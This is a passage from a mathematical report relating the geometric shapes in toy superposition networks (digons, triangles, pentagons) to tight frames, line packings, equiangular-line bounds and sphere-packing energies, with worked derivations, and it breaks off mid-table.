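# Frame theory, spherical codes and uniform polytopes in toy models of superposition

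## The toy model and how its features become points in space

In superposition, a neural network stores more features than it has dimensions, so some features have to overlap. A feature here is a property of the input that the network represents, and a dimension is one of the numbers in an internal layer. In *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), Elhage, Hume and colleagues trained very small networks under this constraint and examined how the features were arranged. In one series of runs, each network had to pass 400 features through 30 dimensions. The features were equally common, equally important and independent of one another, but training still grouped them into a few regular shapes, such as opposite pairs, triangles, tetrahedra and pentagons.

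Mathematicians know these shapes from other problems. Tight frames, line packings, spherical codes and the Thomson problem (placing electrons on a sphere so that they repel each other as little as possible) all give an exact meaning to spreading vectors evenly. For small numbers of vectors, the best arrangements are often familiar shapes. This report is about how much of the networks' behaviour follows from that mathematics.

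The toy model came out of interpretability research, which tries to explain what a network computes by examining its internals. This is harder because many neurons are "polysemantic", meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. Superposition is a leading explanation, though not the only one. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that polysemantic neurons can arise even when a network has enough neurons to give each feature its own. Elhage and colleagues had safety in mind, because a complete list of a model's features would help show that it has no machinery for deliberate deception, and superposition makes such a list hard to compile. Efforts to compile one led to sparse autoencoders, a tool for splitting a language model's activations into separate interpretable features, as *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (2026) recounts.

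Elhage and colleagues expected superposition to carry over to real networks, but they were much less sure that the regular shapes would. They wrote that the geometry seemed "too elegant to be true", and thought there was a good chance that it was at least partly specific to their model. Guo, Liu and Gore (2026), in *Emergent phases of superposition*, link the shapes to a regime with few hidden dimensions and only a few features active at once. When both numbers are large, existing analyses describe the vectors statistically, as nearly orthogonal directions with small overlaps.

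### The data, the network and the loss

The input is a list of $n$ numbers $x_1, \dots, x_n$, each representing one feature. Nobody has a reliable list of the true features of a real network, so Elhage and colleagues used synthetic ones. Each feature is zero with probability $S$, its sparsity, and otherwise takes a value uniform on $[0,1]$. Its activation probability is therefore $p = 1 - S$. With 400 features and $p = 0.05$, about 20 are active on a typical input. Sparsity is meant to mimic natural data, where most image patches contain no dog's head and most words do not refer to Martin Luther King. The uniform distribution is an arbitrary choice, and Guo and colleagues use values between 0 and 2 instead. The restriction to non-negative values matters much more.

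The network has two steps. First it multiplies the input by an $m \times n$ matrix $W$, with $m$ smaller than $n$, to get $m$ hidden numbers:

$$h = Wx = x_1 w_1 + x_2 w_2 + \dots + x_n w_n.$$

Here $w_i$ is column $i$ of $W$, the feature vector of feature $i$. It has $m$ entries, so it is a point in $m$-dimensional space, or equivalently an arrow from the origin to that point. If only feature 3 is active, with value 0.7, the hidden state is $0.7\,w_3$. If several features are active, the hidden state is the sum of their arrows, each scaled by its feature's value.

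The second step tries to get all $n$ numbers back:

$$x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^T h + b) = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^T W x + b).$$

ReLU, the rectified linear unit, replaces each negative entry with zero and leaves the others unchanged. The bias $b$ consists of $n$ constants learned along with $W$. Because the readout uses the transpose of $W$, the same arrow writes feature $i$ into the hidden state and reads it out, so each feature has one direction.

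Training adjusts $W$ and $b$ to reduce a weighted squared error, summed over inputs,

$$L = \sum_x \sum_i I_i\,(x_i - x'_i)^2,$$

where the importance $I_i$ sets how much an error in feature $i$ costs. For interchangeable features every $I_i$ is 1. Nothing in this loss refers to angles or polytopes, so whatever geometry appears has to come from the reconstruction error.

The network needs the ReLU to store more features than it has hidden dimensions. Elhage and colleagues trained a version without it, on 20 features of steadily decreasing importance and 5 hidden dimensions. This linear network stored the five most important features at right angles and dropped the other fifteen, much as principal component analysis would. The network with the ReLU did the same when every feature was always active, but began to store more than five as the features became sparser.

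### From weights to points

The inner product of two vectors, $w_i \cdot w_j$, is the product of their lengths and the cosine of the angle between them. It is positive when they point in broadly the same direction, zero at a right angle and negative when they point apart. Before the ReLU, the readout of feature $i$ is

$$|w_i|^2 x_i \;+\; \sum_{j \neq i} (w_i \cdot w_j)\, x_j \;+\; b_i.$$

The first term is the signal. The sum is the interference, the part of feature $i$'s readout that comes from other active features.

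These coefficients are all entries of the Gram matrix $G = W^T W$, an $n \times n$ matrix with squared lengths on the diagonal and inner products everywhere else. If $G$ were the identity matrix and $b$ were zero, the network would copy its input perfectly. But the identity has rank $n$, and $G$ has rank at most $m$, which is less than $n$, because $W$ maps into $m$ dimensions. Training therefore has to find the least harmful substitute of rank at most $m$.

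The network's output depends on $W$ only through $G$. Rotating or reflecting all the feature vectors together replaces $W$ by $OW$ for an orthogonal matrix $O$, which leaves the output unchanged because $(OW)^T(OW) = W^T W$. Conversely, *Frame potentials and the geometry of frames* (Bodmann and Haas, 2014) proves that if two spanning sets of vectors have the same Gram matrix, some rotation or reflection carries one onto the other. *Topics on mathematical crystallography* (2014) gives a short argument for real vectors. It picks $m$ vectors from the first set that form a basis and considers the linear map that sends each to its counterpart in the second set. The inner products agree, so this map preserves lengths and angles. Each remaining vector is determined by its inner products with the basis, which also agree, so the map sends it to its counterpart too.

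Conversely, every symmetric matrix of rank $m$ with no negative eigenvalues is the Gram matrix of some $n$ points in $m$ dimensions. Choosing such a matrix is therefore equivalent to choosing $n$ points, up to rotation and reflection, which is why a trained network can be described as having a shape. Elhage and colleagues give the smallest interesting case, in which the ways of storing three features in a plane correspond exactly to triangles. The freedom to rotate depends on the hidden layer having no activation function, because a ReLU there would make the coordinate axes special directions.

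### Two features on a line

Suppose there are two features and one hidden dimension, with $W = [1, -1]$ and no bias. The feature vectors point in opposite directions along a line, an arrangement called a digon or antipodal pair. The hidden state is the single number $h = x_1 - x_2$, and

$$G = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \\ -1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad x' = \big(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2),\ \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1)\big).$$

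If only feature 1 is active, at 0.7, the values before the ReLU are $0.7$ and $-0.7$. The ReLU turns the second into zero, which is correct because feature 2 is absent. By symmetry, decoding is also exact when only feature 2 is active, so one number is enough to recover both feature values when only one feature is active.

Reconstruction errors appear when both features are active. An input of $(0.7, 0.4)$ gives $h = 0.3$ and comes back as $(0.3, 0)$. Each readout is too low by the smaller of the two input values, so $(1, 1)$ comes back as $(0, 0)$.

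Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, calculate the error from this arrangement in the simplified case where an active feature always has the value 1. The pair makes an error only when both features fire, which happens with probability $p^2$, so the expected squared error is $2p^2$. If the network instead gives feature 1 the whole dimension and always reports feature 2 as zero, the expected error is $p$. The digon therefore has the lower error whenever $p$ is below one half. This comparison slightly favors the digon, because a network that drops feature 2 can use its bias to output the average value $p$ instead of zero. That reduces the error to $p(1-p)$ and lowers the threshold to one third. The digon's error is still much lower for sparse features. At $p = 0.05$ it is 0.005, compared with 0.0475 for the better of the two alternatives.

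No linear readout can match this. The hidden number $h$ is the difference of two independent quantities with equal variance, so the best linear prediction of either feature from $h$ explains exactly half of its variance, however rare the features are. Shi and colleagues conclude that a linear probe's poor score on a feature does not show that the feature is missing.

### Three features in a plane

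Now take three unit vectors in two dimensions, at 120 degrees to one another. The cosine of 120 degrees is $-\tfrac12$, so

$$G = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -\tfrac12 & -\tfrac12 \\ -\tfrac12 & 1 & -\tfrac12 \\ -\tfrac12 & -\tfrac12 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

If feature 1 alone is active with value $t$, the values before the ReLU are $t$, $-t/2$ and $-t/2$, and the output is $(t, 0, 0)$. Decoding is again exact, for any $t$. With two features active, the readouts shrink. The input $(1,1,0)$ comes back as $(\tfrac12, \tfrac12, 0)$, which has the right features active but at half their original values. With all three equally active, the arrows cancel, so the input $(1,1,1)$ maps to $h = 0$, the same hidden state as an empty input. Shi and colleagues point out that no decoder could tell these two inputs apart.

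Some loss is unavoidable, because a matrix that takes $n$ numbers to $m$ must send at least $n - m$ independent directions of input space to zero. The only choice is which ones. For the digon, the lost direction is $(1,1)$, and for the triangle it is $(1,1,1)$. The triangle can be built by taking three perpendicular unit vectors in space, flattening them along $(1,1,1)$ and rescaling. Elhage and colleagues argue that this is the best direction to lose when features are equally important and sparse, because it represents all the features being active at once. At $p = 0.05$, all three features are active together on one input in 8,000.

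Both examples rely on the same property of the ReLU. The readout of an inactive feature should be zero. If interference pushes it below zero, the ReLU sets it back to zero and no error remains, but the ReLU does not correct positive interference. Suppose we reverse the third arrow of the triangle, so that it makes 60-degree angles with the other two. The three lines through the origin stay the same, and so does the absolute value of every inner product. The linear model's interference cost is a sum of squared inner products, so it does not change. But the ReLU model now maps the input $(1,0,0)$ to $(1, 0, \tfrac12)$, which wrongly shows the third feature as active.

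This protection covers only inactive features. An active feature with negative interference gets a readout that is too low, as happened with $(0.7, 0.4)$ on the line. The protection also requires inputs that are never negative. If feature 1 of the digon could take the value $-0.7$, the network would output $0.7$ for feature 2. A negative bias extends the protection a little by pulling small positive interference below zero, but it also lowers the readouts of active features, so the feature vectors have to grow longer to compensate.

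### A fraction of a dimension

In the digon two features share one dimension, and in the triangle three share two. To measure such sharing for a single feature inside a large network, Elhage and colleagues define the feature dimensionality

$$D_i = \frac{|w_i|^4}{\sum_j (w_i \cdot w_j)^2}.$$

(They equivalently write it with $|w_i|^2$ in the numerator and the unit vector along $w_i$ in the denominator's sum.) The sum runs over all features, including $i$ itself. In terms of the Gram matrix, $D_i$ is the square of the $i$-th diagonal entry divided by the sum of the squares along row $i$. A feature at right angles to all the others has $D_i = 1$, which means it has a dimension to itself. A feature the network has dropped counts as 0.

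For either member of a digon the row is $(1, -1)$ up to order, so

$$D = \frac{1}{1 + 1} = \frac12.$$

For a corner of the triangle,

$$D = \frac{1}{1 + \tfrac14 + \tfrac14} = \frac23.$$

These fractions let researchers identify shapes in networks with too many dimensions to draw, but they do not prove that a shape is present. $D_i$ squares the inner products, which discards their signs, so the triangle with one arrow reversed still gives a fraction of two thirds for every arrow, although it decodes worse.

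Larger arrangements can combine the small ones. Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Superposition*, give the example of five features in three dimensions, labelled rock, paper, scissors, heads and tails:

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} \tfrac12 & \tfrac12 & -1 & 0 & 0 \\ \tfrac{\sqrt3}{2} & -\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2} & 0 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 & 1 & -1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The first three columns form a triangle in the horizontal plane and the last two a digon on the vertical axis. Every inner product between the two groups is zero, so a coin toss doesn't interfere with reading out a hand sign, and the Gram matrix splits into the $3 \times 3$ and $2 \times 2$ blocks already computed. Shuffling the order of the features would hide the blocks but wouldn't change any feature's dimensionality. The three triangle features have dimensionality two thirds each and the two digon features one half each, which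 adds up to 3, the number of hidden dimensions. Shi and colleagues give a general rule due to Scherlis and colleagues, who studied the same quantity in 2022 under the name of capacity. The dimensionalities sum to at most the rank of $W$, and so to at most $m$. When the sum reaches that limit, the feature vectors must form tight frames inside mutually perpendicular subspaces.

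## Theorems on evenly spread vectors: tight frames and line packings

The limit on the sum of feature dimensionalities is one of several results about fitting $n$ vectors into $m$ dimensions when $n$ is larger than $m$. These results hold for any set of vectors, trained or not. Each gives the best that a network could achieve on some measure of spread, though training may not optimize any of those measures.

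### The least possible total overlap

The total squared overlap of $n$ unit vectors is the sum of $(w_i \cdot w_j)^2$ over all ordered pairs of different vectors. (Frame theorists usually include the $n$ terms with $i=j$, each equal to 1, and call the result the frame potential.) When $n$ exceeds $m$, the Gram matrix cannot be the identity, so the total squared overlap cannot be zero.

Shi and colleagues derive the minimum from the eigenvalues of the Gram matrix $G$. Its diagonal entries are all 1, so its trace is $n$, and the trace is also the sum of the eigenvalues. Its rank is at most $m$, so at most $m$ eigenvalues $\lambda_1, \dots, \lambda_m$ differ from zero. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then gives

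$$n^2 = (\lambda_1 + \dots + \lambda_m)^2 \le m\,(\lambda_1^2 + \dots + \lambda_m^2).$$

For a symmetric matrix, the sum of the squared eigenvalues equals the sum of the squares of all the entries. The diagonal accounts for $n$ of that sum, which leaves

$$\sum_{i \neq j} (w_i \cdot w_j)^2 \;\ge\; \frac{n^2}{m} - n \;=\; \frac{n(n-m)}{m}.$$

Cauchy–Schwarz becomes an equality only when all $m$ eigenvalues are equal, and since they add up to $n$, each must be $n/m$. The frame operator $WW^T$ has the same nonzero eigenvalues as $G$, so the minimum occurs exactly when $WW^T = \frac{n}{m} I$. Vectors with this property form a tight frame. The sum of $(w_i \cdot u)^2$ is then $n/m$ for every unit vector $u$, but the vectors need not sum to zero. *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues, 2022) compares a tight frame to a dataset whose principal components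 all have the same variance.

Many different sets of vectors are tight frames, so minimizing total overlap leaves much of the arrangement undetermined. In the plane, a set of unit vectors is a tight frame exactly when doubling every vector's angle gives vectors that sum to zero. The corners of any regular polygon with at least three corners pass this test. So does an equilateral triangle combined with two perpendicular unit vectors, at any angle to each other, because the triangle contributes $\frac32 I$ to the frame operator and the perpendicular pair contributes $I$.

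Suppose a network has no ReLU, its features are uncorrelated with equal variance $\sigma^2$, and its bias corrects for their means. The expected squared error is then $\sigma^2$ times the sum of the squared entries of $G - I$, which is at least $\sigma^2 n(n-m)/m$ for unit vectors. Shi and colleagues show that no linear readout can get below $\sigma^2(n-m)$, because its matrix has rank at most $m$. If the vectors can be shorter than unit length, the toy model's tied readout reaches this lower value with any $W$ for which $WW^T = I$. A tight frame whose vectors all have squared length $m/n$ satisfies this condition, and so does an arrangement that keeps $m$ features at right angles and drops the others. With identical features, a linear network can therefore reach the minimum error either by sharing dimensions or by dropping features, and every tight frame with this scaling does equally well.

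### The worst pair

A small total can hide a few large overlaps. Coherence measures the largest one, ignoring sign. There are $n(n-1)$ ordered pairs, so the average squared overlap is at least $\frac{n-m}{m(n-1)}$. The largest value cannot be below the average, which gives the Welch bound:

$$\max_{i \neq j} |w_i \cdot w_j| \;\ge\; \sqrt{\frac{n-m}{m(n-1)}}.$$

A set of vectors reaches this bound only if it is a tight frame, meaning its total overlap is minimal, and equiangular, meaning every pair has an overlap of the same size. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) describes the Gram matrix of such an equiangular tight frame (ETF) as a low-rank, entry-by-entry approximation to the identity. The matrix has ones on the diagonal and plus or minus the Welch value everywhere else. The Welch value is about $1/\sqrt m$ when $n$ is much larger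 than $m$.

The pentagon meets the bound on the total of squared inner products but not the Welch bound. Each of its five vectors makes an angle of 72 degrees with two others and 144 degrees with the other two, so the inner products are 0.309 and −0.809. Their squares add up to 1.5 per vector and 7.5 overall, which equals the bound of $5 \cdot 3/2$. The pentagon's coherence is 0.809, which is above the Welch value of 0.612 for five vectors in a plane.

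No arrangement of five lines in a plane has a coherence below 0.809. The five gaps between neighbouring lines add up to 180 degrees, so at least one gap is 36 degrees or less, and the cosine of 36 degrees is 0.809. The lines through the corners of a pentagon have gaps of exactly 36 degrees, so they are a Grassmannian packing, meaning a choice of $n$ lines in $m$ dimensions with the smallest possible coherence. Such a packing exists for every $n$ and $m$, whereas ETFs are rare.

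### When equiangular tight frames exist

In every dimension $m$, a simplex consists of $m+1$ unit vectors whose pairwise inner products are all $-1/m$. Their absolute value equals the Welch value for $n = m+1$, which is $1/m$. The digon, the triangle and the tetrahedron are the simplices in one, two and three dimensions.

For larger $n$ there is an upper limit, which mathematicians call Gerzon's bound. Turn each vector of an equiangular set into the $m \times m$ matrix $w_i w_i^T$. The inner product of two such matrices, multiplying entry by entry and adding, is $(w_i \cdot w_j)^2$. This is 1 for a matrix with itself and some fixed number below 1 for any two different ones, which makes the matrices linearly independent. They are symmetric, and the symmetric $m \times m$ matrices form a space of dimension $m(m+1)/2$, so

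$$n \le \frac{m(m+1)}{2}.$$

In the plane the limit is three lines, reached by the lines through the center and each corner of an equilateral triangle. In space it is six, reached by the lines joining opposite corners of an icosahedron. In dimension 7 the limit is 28, and *Real equiangular lines in dimensions 18–20 and sharp fixed-angle bounds* (Djaljapayan, Liao and Yu, 2026) gives a compact construction that reaches it. For each pair chosen from eight coordinates, write $\frac34$ in those two places and $-\frac14$ in the other six. All 28 vectors are perpendicular to $(1,\dots,1)$, so they lie in seven dimensions. Two of them have inner product $\frac12$ if their pairs share a coordinate and $-\frac12$ if not, and each has squared length $\frac32$, so the cosine of the angle between any two lines is $\frac13$. Dimension 23 also reaches its limit, with 276 lines.

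These are exceptions. According to *Asymmetric multiscalar fixed points from equiangular tight frames* (2026), the only real ETFs in dimensions up to 4 are orthonormal bases, simplices and the six icosahedron diagonals. A duality that Ivanitskiy and colleagues call the Naimark complement partly explains this. If $n$ vectors in $m$ dimensions form an ETF with Gram matrix $G$, then $\frac{m}{n}G$ is a projection of rank $m$. Subtracting it from the identity and rescaling gives the Gram matrix of an ETF of $n$ vectors in $n-m$ dimensions, with the sign of every inner product between distinct vectors reversed. An ETF of $m+2$ vectors would therefore have a partner in the plane, where at most three lines can be equiangular, so none exists when $m$ is 2 or more.

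Other restrictions come from graph theory. Fickus, Jasper and Mixon (2026), in *The Singer–Zauner gap for equiangular tight frames*, recall how to turn a real ETF into a graph. We choose one vector, flip the others where necessary so that their inner products with it are positive, and remove their components along it. The inner products between the remaining parts take only two values. Joining the pairs that have one of those values gives a strongly regular graph, in which the number of common neighbours of two points depends only on whether they are joined. For the icosahedron, if the chosen vector is the top corner, the other five form the ring below it, and the graph is a five-cycle. Researchers have catalogued strongly regular graphs for decades, so much is known about which real ETFs can exist.

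The maximum number of equiangular lines in dimensions 18, 19 and 20 was a long-standing open question until 2026, when Djaljapayan and colleagues, working with OpenAI's GPT-6, proved that the maximums are 57, 72 and 90. The best published upper bounds had been 59, 74 and 94. This result completes the table of maximums up to dimension 41, with 276 lines in every dimension from 24 to 41. The proof for dimension 18 begins with the same trace inequality that gives the bound on total overlap. Older results show that the common cosine of 57 lines must be one of $\frac15, \frac17, \frac19, \dots$, and the inequality rules out all of these except $\frac15$. The cosine is therefore 0.2, slightly above the Welch value of 0.197, so the 57 lines are equiangular but not tight.

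The maximum number of equiangular lines is known for only a few dimensions above 41. More is known when the angle is fixed in advance. *Classification of equiangular lines with fixed angle $\arccos(1/(1+2\sqrt{2}))$* (Gossett, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) determines the maximum for that angle in every dimension. This appears to be the first angle settled in every dimension since Lemmens and Seidel settled cosine $\frac13$ in 1973. At cosine $\frac13$, the maximum stays at 28 lines from dimension 7 through dimension 15.

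Zauner conjectured that $m^2$ equiangular lines exist in every complex dimension $m$. *Real Fiducial Vectors Only Exist in Dimensions $d\equiv 3 \pmod{4}$* (2026) reports that the conjecture now has a proof, after mathematicians supplied the two number-theoretic results that an earlier argument depended on. Fickus and colleagues showed that no complex ETF has more than $m^2-m+1$ but fewer than $m^2$ vectors, using an argument that originated from an internal OpenAI model. The toy model's weights are real numbers, so the sparser real theory applies to it.

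### The sum of the dimensionalities

The limit of $m$ on the sum of the feature dimensionalities holds for vectors of any length. Scherlis and colleagues proved it first, and Ivanov and colleagues found a shorter proof. Write $F = WW^T$ for the frame operator and suppose the feature vectors span all $m$ dimensions, so that $F$ has an inverse. (If they do not, the same argument works inside their span and gives the rank of $W$ in place of $m$.) The denominator of $D_i$ is

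$$\sum_j (w_i \cdot w_j)^2 = w_i^T F w_i.$$

The vectors $F^{1/2} w_i$ and $F^{-1/2} w_i$ have inner product $|w_i|^2$. Applying Cauchy–Schwarz to them gives

$$|w_i|^4 \le (w_i^T F w_i)(w_i^T F^{-1} w_i), \qquad\text{so}\qquad D_i \le w_i^T F^{-1} w_i.$$

Summing the right-hand sides over all features gives the trace of $F^{-1} \sum_i w_i w_i^T$. Since $\sum_i w_i w_i^T = F$, the total is the trace of the $m \times m$ identity, which is $m$.

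The proof also shows when the total is exactly $m$. Cauchy–Schwarz must then be an equality for every stored feature, so $F^{1/2} w_i$ and $F^{-1/2} w_i$ are parallel. Every feature vector is therefore an eigenvector of the frame operator, with $F w_i = \lambda w_i$ for some $\lambda$. Eigenvectors with different eigenvalues are perpendicular, so the features fall into groups that occupy perpendicular subspaces and do not interfere with one another. Within a group, the matrices $w_i w_i^T$ add up to $\lambda$ times the identity on that subspace, which is the definition of a tight frame. Conversely, any collection of tight frames in perpendicular subspaces reaches the limit. The resulting shape is a tegum product, like that of the triangle and digon in the rock–paper–scissors example.

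In a group with eigenvalue $\lambda$, the dimensionality is $D_i = |w_i|^2/\lambda$. If $q$ vectors of equal length span $d$ dimensions, this equals $d/q$, which explains simple fractions such as $\frac34$ for the tetrahedron, $\frac25$ for the pentagon and $\frac38$ for eight vectors in three dimensions. Scherlis and colleagues also give $D_i$ a statistical meaning, as the squared correlation between $x_i$ and its readout before the bias and the ReLU when features are uncorrelated and have equal variance. For example, the digon's linear readout explains half of each feature's variance.

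The theorem still allows a wide range of shapes. Scherlis and colleagues proved that any list of numbers between 0 and 1 that adds up to $m$ is the list of dimensionalities of a single tight frame. The main step of the proof splits one vector into two by rotating it against a zero vector in a larger space, which can divide its squared length in any proportion. A network can therefore use its full capacity with one large block containing every feature, or with many small blocks. The dimensionalities in each small block must add up to a whole number, but the network can scale each block independently. In the quadratic model that Scherlis and colleagues solved exactly, all the features that share dimensions end up in one large block, whereas Elhage and colleagues' ReLU networks form small ones. Both models use all or nearly all of their capacity, so the loss must determine the block size.

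Low coherence and full capacity can also conflict. Djaljapayan and colleagues describe 56 equiangular lines in 49 dimensions with cosine $\frac1{19}$, and a bound by Bukh and Cox shows that no 56 lines in 49 dimensions have lower coherence. The construction implies that the nonzero eigenvalues of the Gram matrix are $\frac{24}{19}$ and $\frac{20}{19}$, so this optimal packing is not a tight frame. Each vector has dimensionality 0.868, and the total is 48.6 instead of 49.

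### What association schemes add

If $q$ unit vectors in $d$ dimensions form a tight frame, their Gram matrix is $\frac{q}{d}$ times a projection of rank $d$. This fixes the eigenvalues but not the subspace onto which the matrix projects, and different subspaces can give different shapes. For example, the triangle with a perpendicular pair has the same frame operator as the pentagon, $\frac52 I$, and in both, every vector has dimensionality $\frac25$.

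To narrow this down, Ivanov and colleagues use association schemes, a tool from algebraic combinatorics. A scheme sorts the pairs of points of a set into classes so that the number of ways to get from $i$ to $j$ by a step in one given class and then a step in another depends only on the class of the pair $(i,j)$. The corners of a pentagon have such a scheme, with neighbours in one class and non-neighbours in another. Every matrix whose entries depend only on the class of a pair splits into the same few subspaces, called strata. For the pentagon these are the line through $(1,1,1,1,1)$ and two planes, and the pentagon's Gram matrix projects onto one of the planes. Matching the eigenspaces of a Gram matrix against the strata of a scheme can identify a shape that the eigenvalues alone do not determine. The triangle with a perpendicular pair fails this test because its features do not all have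 the same overlaps with the others. A corner of the triangle has two partners at overlap $-\frac12$, while a member of the pair has a partner at overlap 0.

A tight frame of $d+1$ unit vectors in $d$ dimensions is a simplex if the vectors also add up to zero. Ivanov and colleagues include this condition in their formal statement, although they argue that tightness alone is enough. For such a frame, $G$ sends only one direction to zero, so $G = \frac{d+1}{d}(I - uu^T)$, where $u$ is a unit vector in that direction. The diagonal entries of $G$ are 1, so every entry of $u$ is $\pm 1/\sqrt{d+1}$ and every overlap has size $1/d$. Tightness therefore determines the lines of the simplex but not which way each vector points along its line. For example, reversing one vector of the triangle still gives a tight frame of three unit vectors in the plane. Requiring the vectors to add up to zero is equivalent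 to requiring $u$ to be proportional to $(1,\dots,1)$, which fixes the signs.

With more than $d+1$ vectors, even the lines are not determined. Ivanov and colleagues give the cube and the square antiprism (a cube with its top face turned by 45 degrees) as two arrangements of eight vectors in three dimensions with $D = \frac38$. For the antiprism, this holds only when its height equals that of the cube. If the height is adjusted until all the edges are equal, the frame is no longer tight and the dimensionalities add up to 2.93 instead of 3. Their description of trained shapes as tight frames is therefore an idealization for networks that come close to the limit, as theirs did in a sweep of 3,200 training runs.

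Sorting features by eigenvalue does not separate small shapes that have the same eigenvalue. For example, two perpendicular digons of equal length both have eigenvalue $2|w|^2$, so they lie in a single eigenspace of the frame operator.

### Six vectors in space

The corners of an octahedron form three digons on perpendicular axes. Each axis contains two unit vectors, so the frame operator is $2I$ and every feature has dimensionality $\frac12$. The octahedron is as bad as possible as a line packing, because its six vectors lie on only three lines and the coherence is 1.

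The best packing of six lines in three dimensions consists of the lines through opposite vertices of the icosahedron. *Operators and POVMs generated by Parseval frames* (2026) obtains it from a conference matrix, here a symmetric $6 \times 6$ matrix $C$ with zeros on the diagonal, $\pm1$ elsewhere and $C^2 = 5I$. The eigenvalues of $C$ are $\sqrt5$ and $-\sqrt5$, each with multiplicity three. The matrix $G = I + C/\sqrt5$ therefore has eigenvalues 2 and 0, also with multiplicity three, so it is the Gram matrix of six unit vectors in three dimensions. Every pair has an overlap of size $1/\sqrt5 \approx 0.447$. The frame operator is again $2I$, and every feature again has dimensionality $\frac12$.

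A third arrangement has the same values. The union of any two orthonormal bases of space has frame operator $I + I = 2I$. This union is the octahedron when the second basis is the negative of the first. If the two bases are identical, the features form three pairs that each share an arrow, and no decoder can distinguish the two features in a pair.

| Six unit vectors in space | Total squared overlap | $D$ of each feature | Coherence | Largest signed inner product |
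|---|---|---|---|---|
| Octahedron | 6 | 1/2 | 1 | 0 |
| Icosahedron diagonals | 6 | 1/2 | 0.447 | 0.447 |
| Three duplicated vectors | 6 | 1/2 | 1 | 1 |

Total overlap and dimensionality are the same in all three rows. Coherence is lowest for the diagonals, but no better for the octahedron than for the duplicates. The octahedron is best by the signed column, and also by the ReLU loss when features are sparse. Whichever way the vectors point along the icosahedron's diagonals, some inner products are positive, because at most four vectors in three-dimensional space can have pairwise negative inner products.

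Association schemes distinguish the octahedron from the six diagonals of the icosahedron. The octahedron's corners form a scheme in which opposite corners are one class and all other pairs of distinct corners are another. The six diagonals don't form a scheme, whichever way we point the vector along each one. If they did, all rows of their Gram matrix $G$ would have the same sum, and that sum would be an eigenvalue of $G$, so 0 or 2. But each row sums to 1 plus an odd multiple of $1/\sqrt5$, which is irrational. A classification of shapes by association schemes therefore excludes the best packing of six lines in space.

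### What each criterion predicts for the toy model

Elhage and colleagues trained networks with 400 identical features and 30 hidden dimensions. If training minimized the total overlap of 400 unit vectors, the result would be some tight frame, with $D = \frac{30}{400} = 0.075$ for every feature and no tendency to form small groups. The vectors could not form an ETF, because at most 276 lines in 30 dimensions can be equiangular, although Gerzon's bound alone would allow up to 465.

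Training does not minimize coherence. Minimizing it would spread the 400 lines as far apart as possible, and the best packing has coherence far below 1 (the Welch value is 0.176). A digon has coherence 1, so a network that minimized coherence would never produce one, yet digons are among the most common shapes in the trained networks.

The capacity theorem fits the observations better, provided that training uses all the available capacity. It then predicts tight frames in perpendicular subspaces, and digons, triangles, tetrahedra and pentagons are all tight frames. It also limits the sum of the dimensionalities to 30, so a network that uses only one of these shapes can store at most 60 features in digons, 45 in triangles, 40 in tetrahedra or 75 in pentagons, and has to drop the rest. But a single tight frame of all 400 features would also use all the capacity, as would 30 features at right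 angles with the other 370 dropped.

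## Calculations from the loss: why digons, triangles and pentagons have low energy

Many arrangements use all of a network's capacity, so the choice among them depends on the reconstruction error that each one leaves. Elhage and colleagues estimated this error by sorting the inputs according to how many features are active. For features with activation probability $p$, the expected loss is

$$L = (1-p)^n L_0 + p(1-p)^{n-1} L_1 + p^2(1-p)^{n-2} L_2 + \dots,$$

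where $L_k$ adds up the average error over every choice of $k$ active features. The term $L_0$ comes from empty inputs. It equals the sum of $\mathrm{ReLU}(b_i)^2$, so it vanishes when no bias is positive. As $p$ goes to zero, $L_1$ becomes the term that matters.

### One active feature

Suppose only feature $i$ is active, with value $t$. Its own readout should be $t$ and all the others should be zero. With equal importance, this gives

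$$L_1 = \sum_i \int_0^1 \Big[\big(t - \mathrm{ReLU}(|w_i|^2 t + b_i)\big)^2 + \sum_{j \neq i} \mathrm{ReLU}(w_i \cdot w_j\, t + b_j)^2\Big]\,dt.$$

Elhage and colleagues simplify this by giving stored features unit length, dropped features zero length and every feature zero bias. A stored feature then reads back its own value exactly. A dropped feature contributes the integral of $t^2$, which is $\frac13$, and each positive inner product contributes a third of its square. Multiplying by 3 gives

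$$3L_1 = (\text{number of dropped features}) + \sum_{i \neq j} \mathrm{ReLU}(w_i \cdot w_j)^2.$$

The last sum is a packing energy for points on a sphere, which this report calls the ReLU energy. It counts each pair of vectors twice, once in each order. On this scale, dropping one feature adds 1 to the loss. Adding a feature therefore lowers the loss only if the squares of its positive inner products with the other vectors add up to less than one half. A new vector at 45 degrees to one other vector, with no other positive inner products, leaves the loss unchanged.

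With 400 features and $p = 0.05$, about 20 features are active on a typical input, and almost no input has exactly one active feature. The calculation is still useful because perpendicular groups of features do not interfere, so the loss is a sum over groups and the expansion applies to each group separately. In a triangle at $p = 0.05$, 95% of the inputs that activate any of its three features activate only one. The approximation gets worse as the groups get larger.

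*On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) uses a similar expansion for an autoencoder whose weights are the true feature vectors. In the sparse limit, the autoencoder's reconstruction loss is zero whenever no two feature vectors have a positive inner product.

### Charges on a sphere and other packing problems

The Thomson problem, which came from J. J. Thomson's work on atomic structure, is to arrange points on a sphere to minimize their Coulomb energy, the sum of $1/|w_i - w_j|$ over all pairs. It remains hard for large numbers of points, and *Efficient Searches for Low-Energy Structures in Clusters with Thousands of Particles* (2026) reports arrangements with lower energy than earlier searches found. The Tammes problem is to maximize the smallest distance between any two points, and its solutions are the optimal spherical codes.

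For unit vectors, $|w_i - w_j|^2 = 2 - 2\,w_i \cdot w_j$, so the Tammes problem, which maximizes the smallest distance, is equivalent to minimizing the largest signed inner product. *Majorization and minimal energy on spheres* (Musin, 2020) places the Thomson and Tammes problems in one family, where two points at distance $r$ have energy $1/r^t$. The Thomson problem is the case $t = 1$. As $t$ grows, the closest pairs dominate the sum, and the limit $t \to \infty$ is the Tammes problem.

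The energies differ most for vectors that point away from each other:

| Angle between two unit vectors | Squared overlap | Coulomb energy | ReLU energy |
|---|---|---|---|
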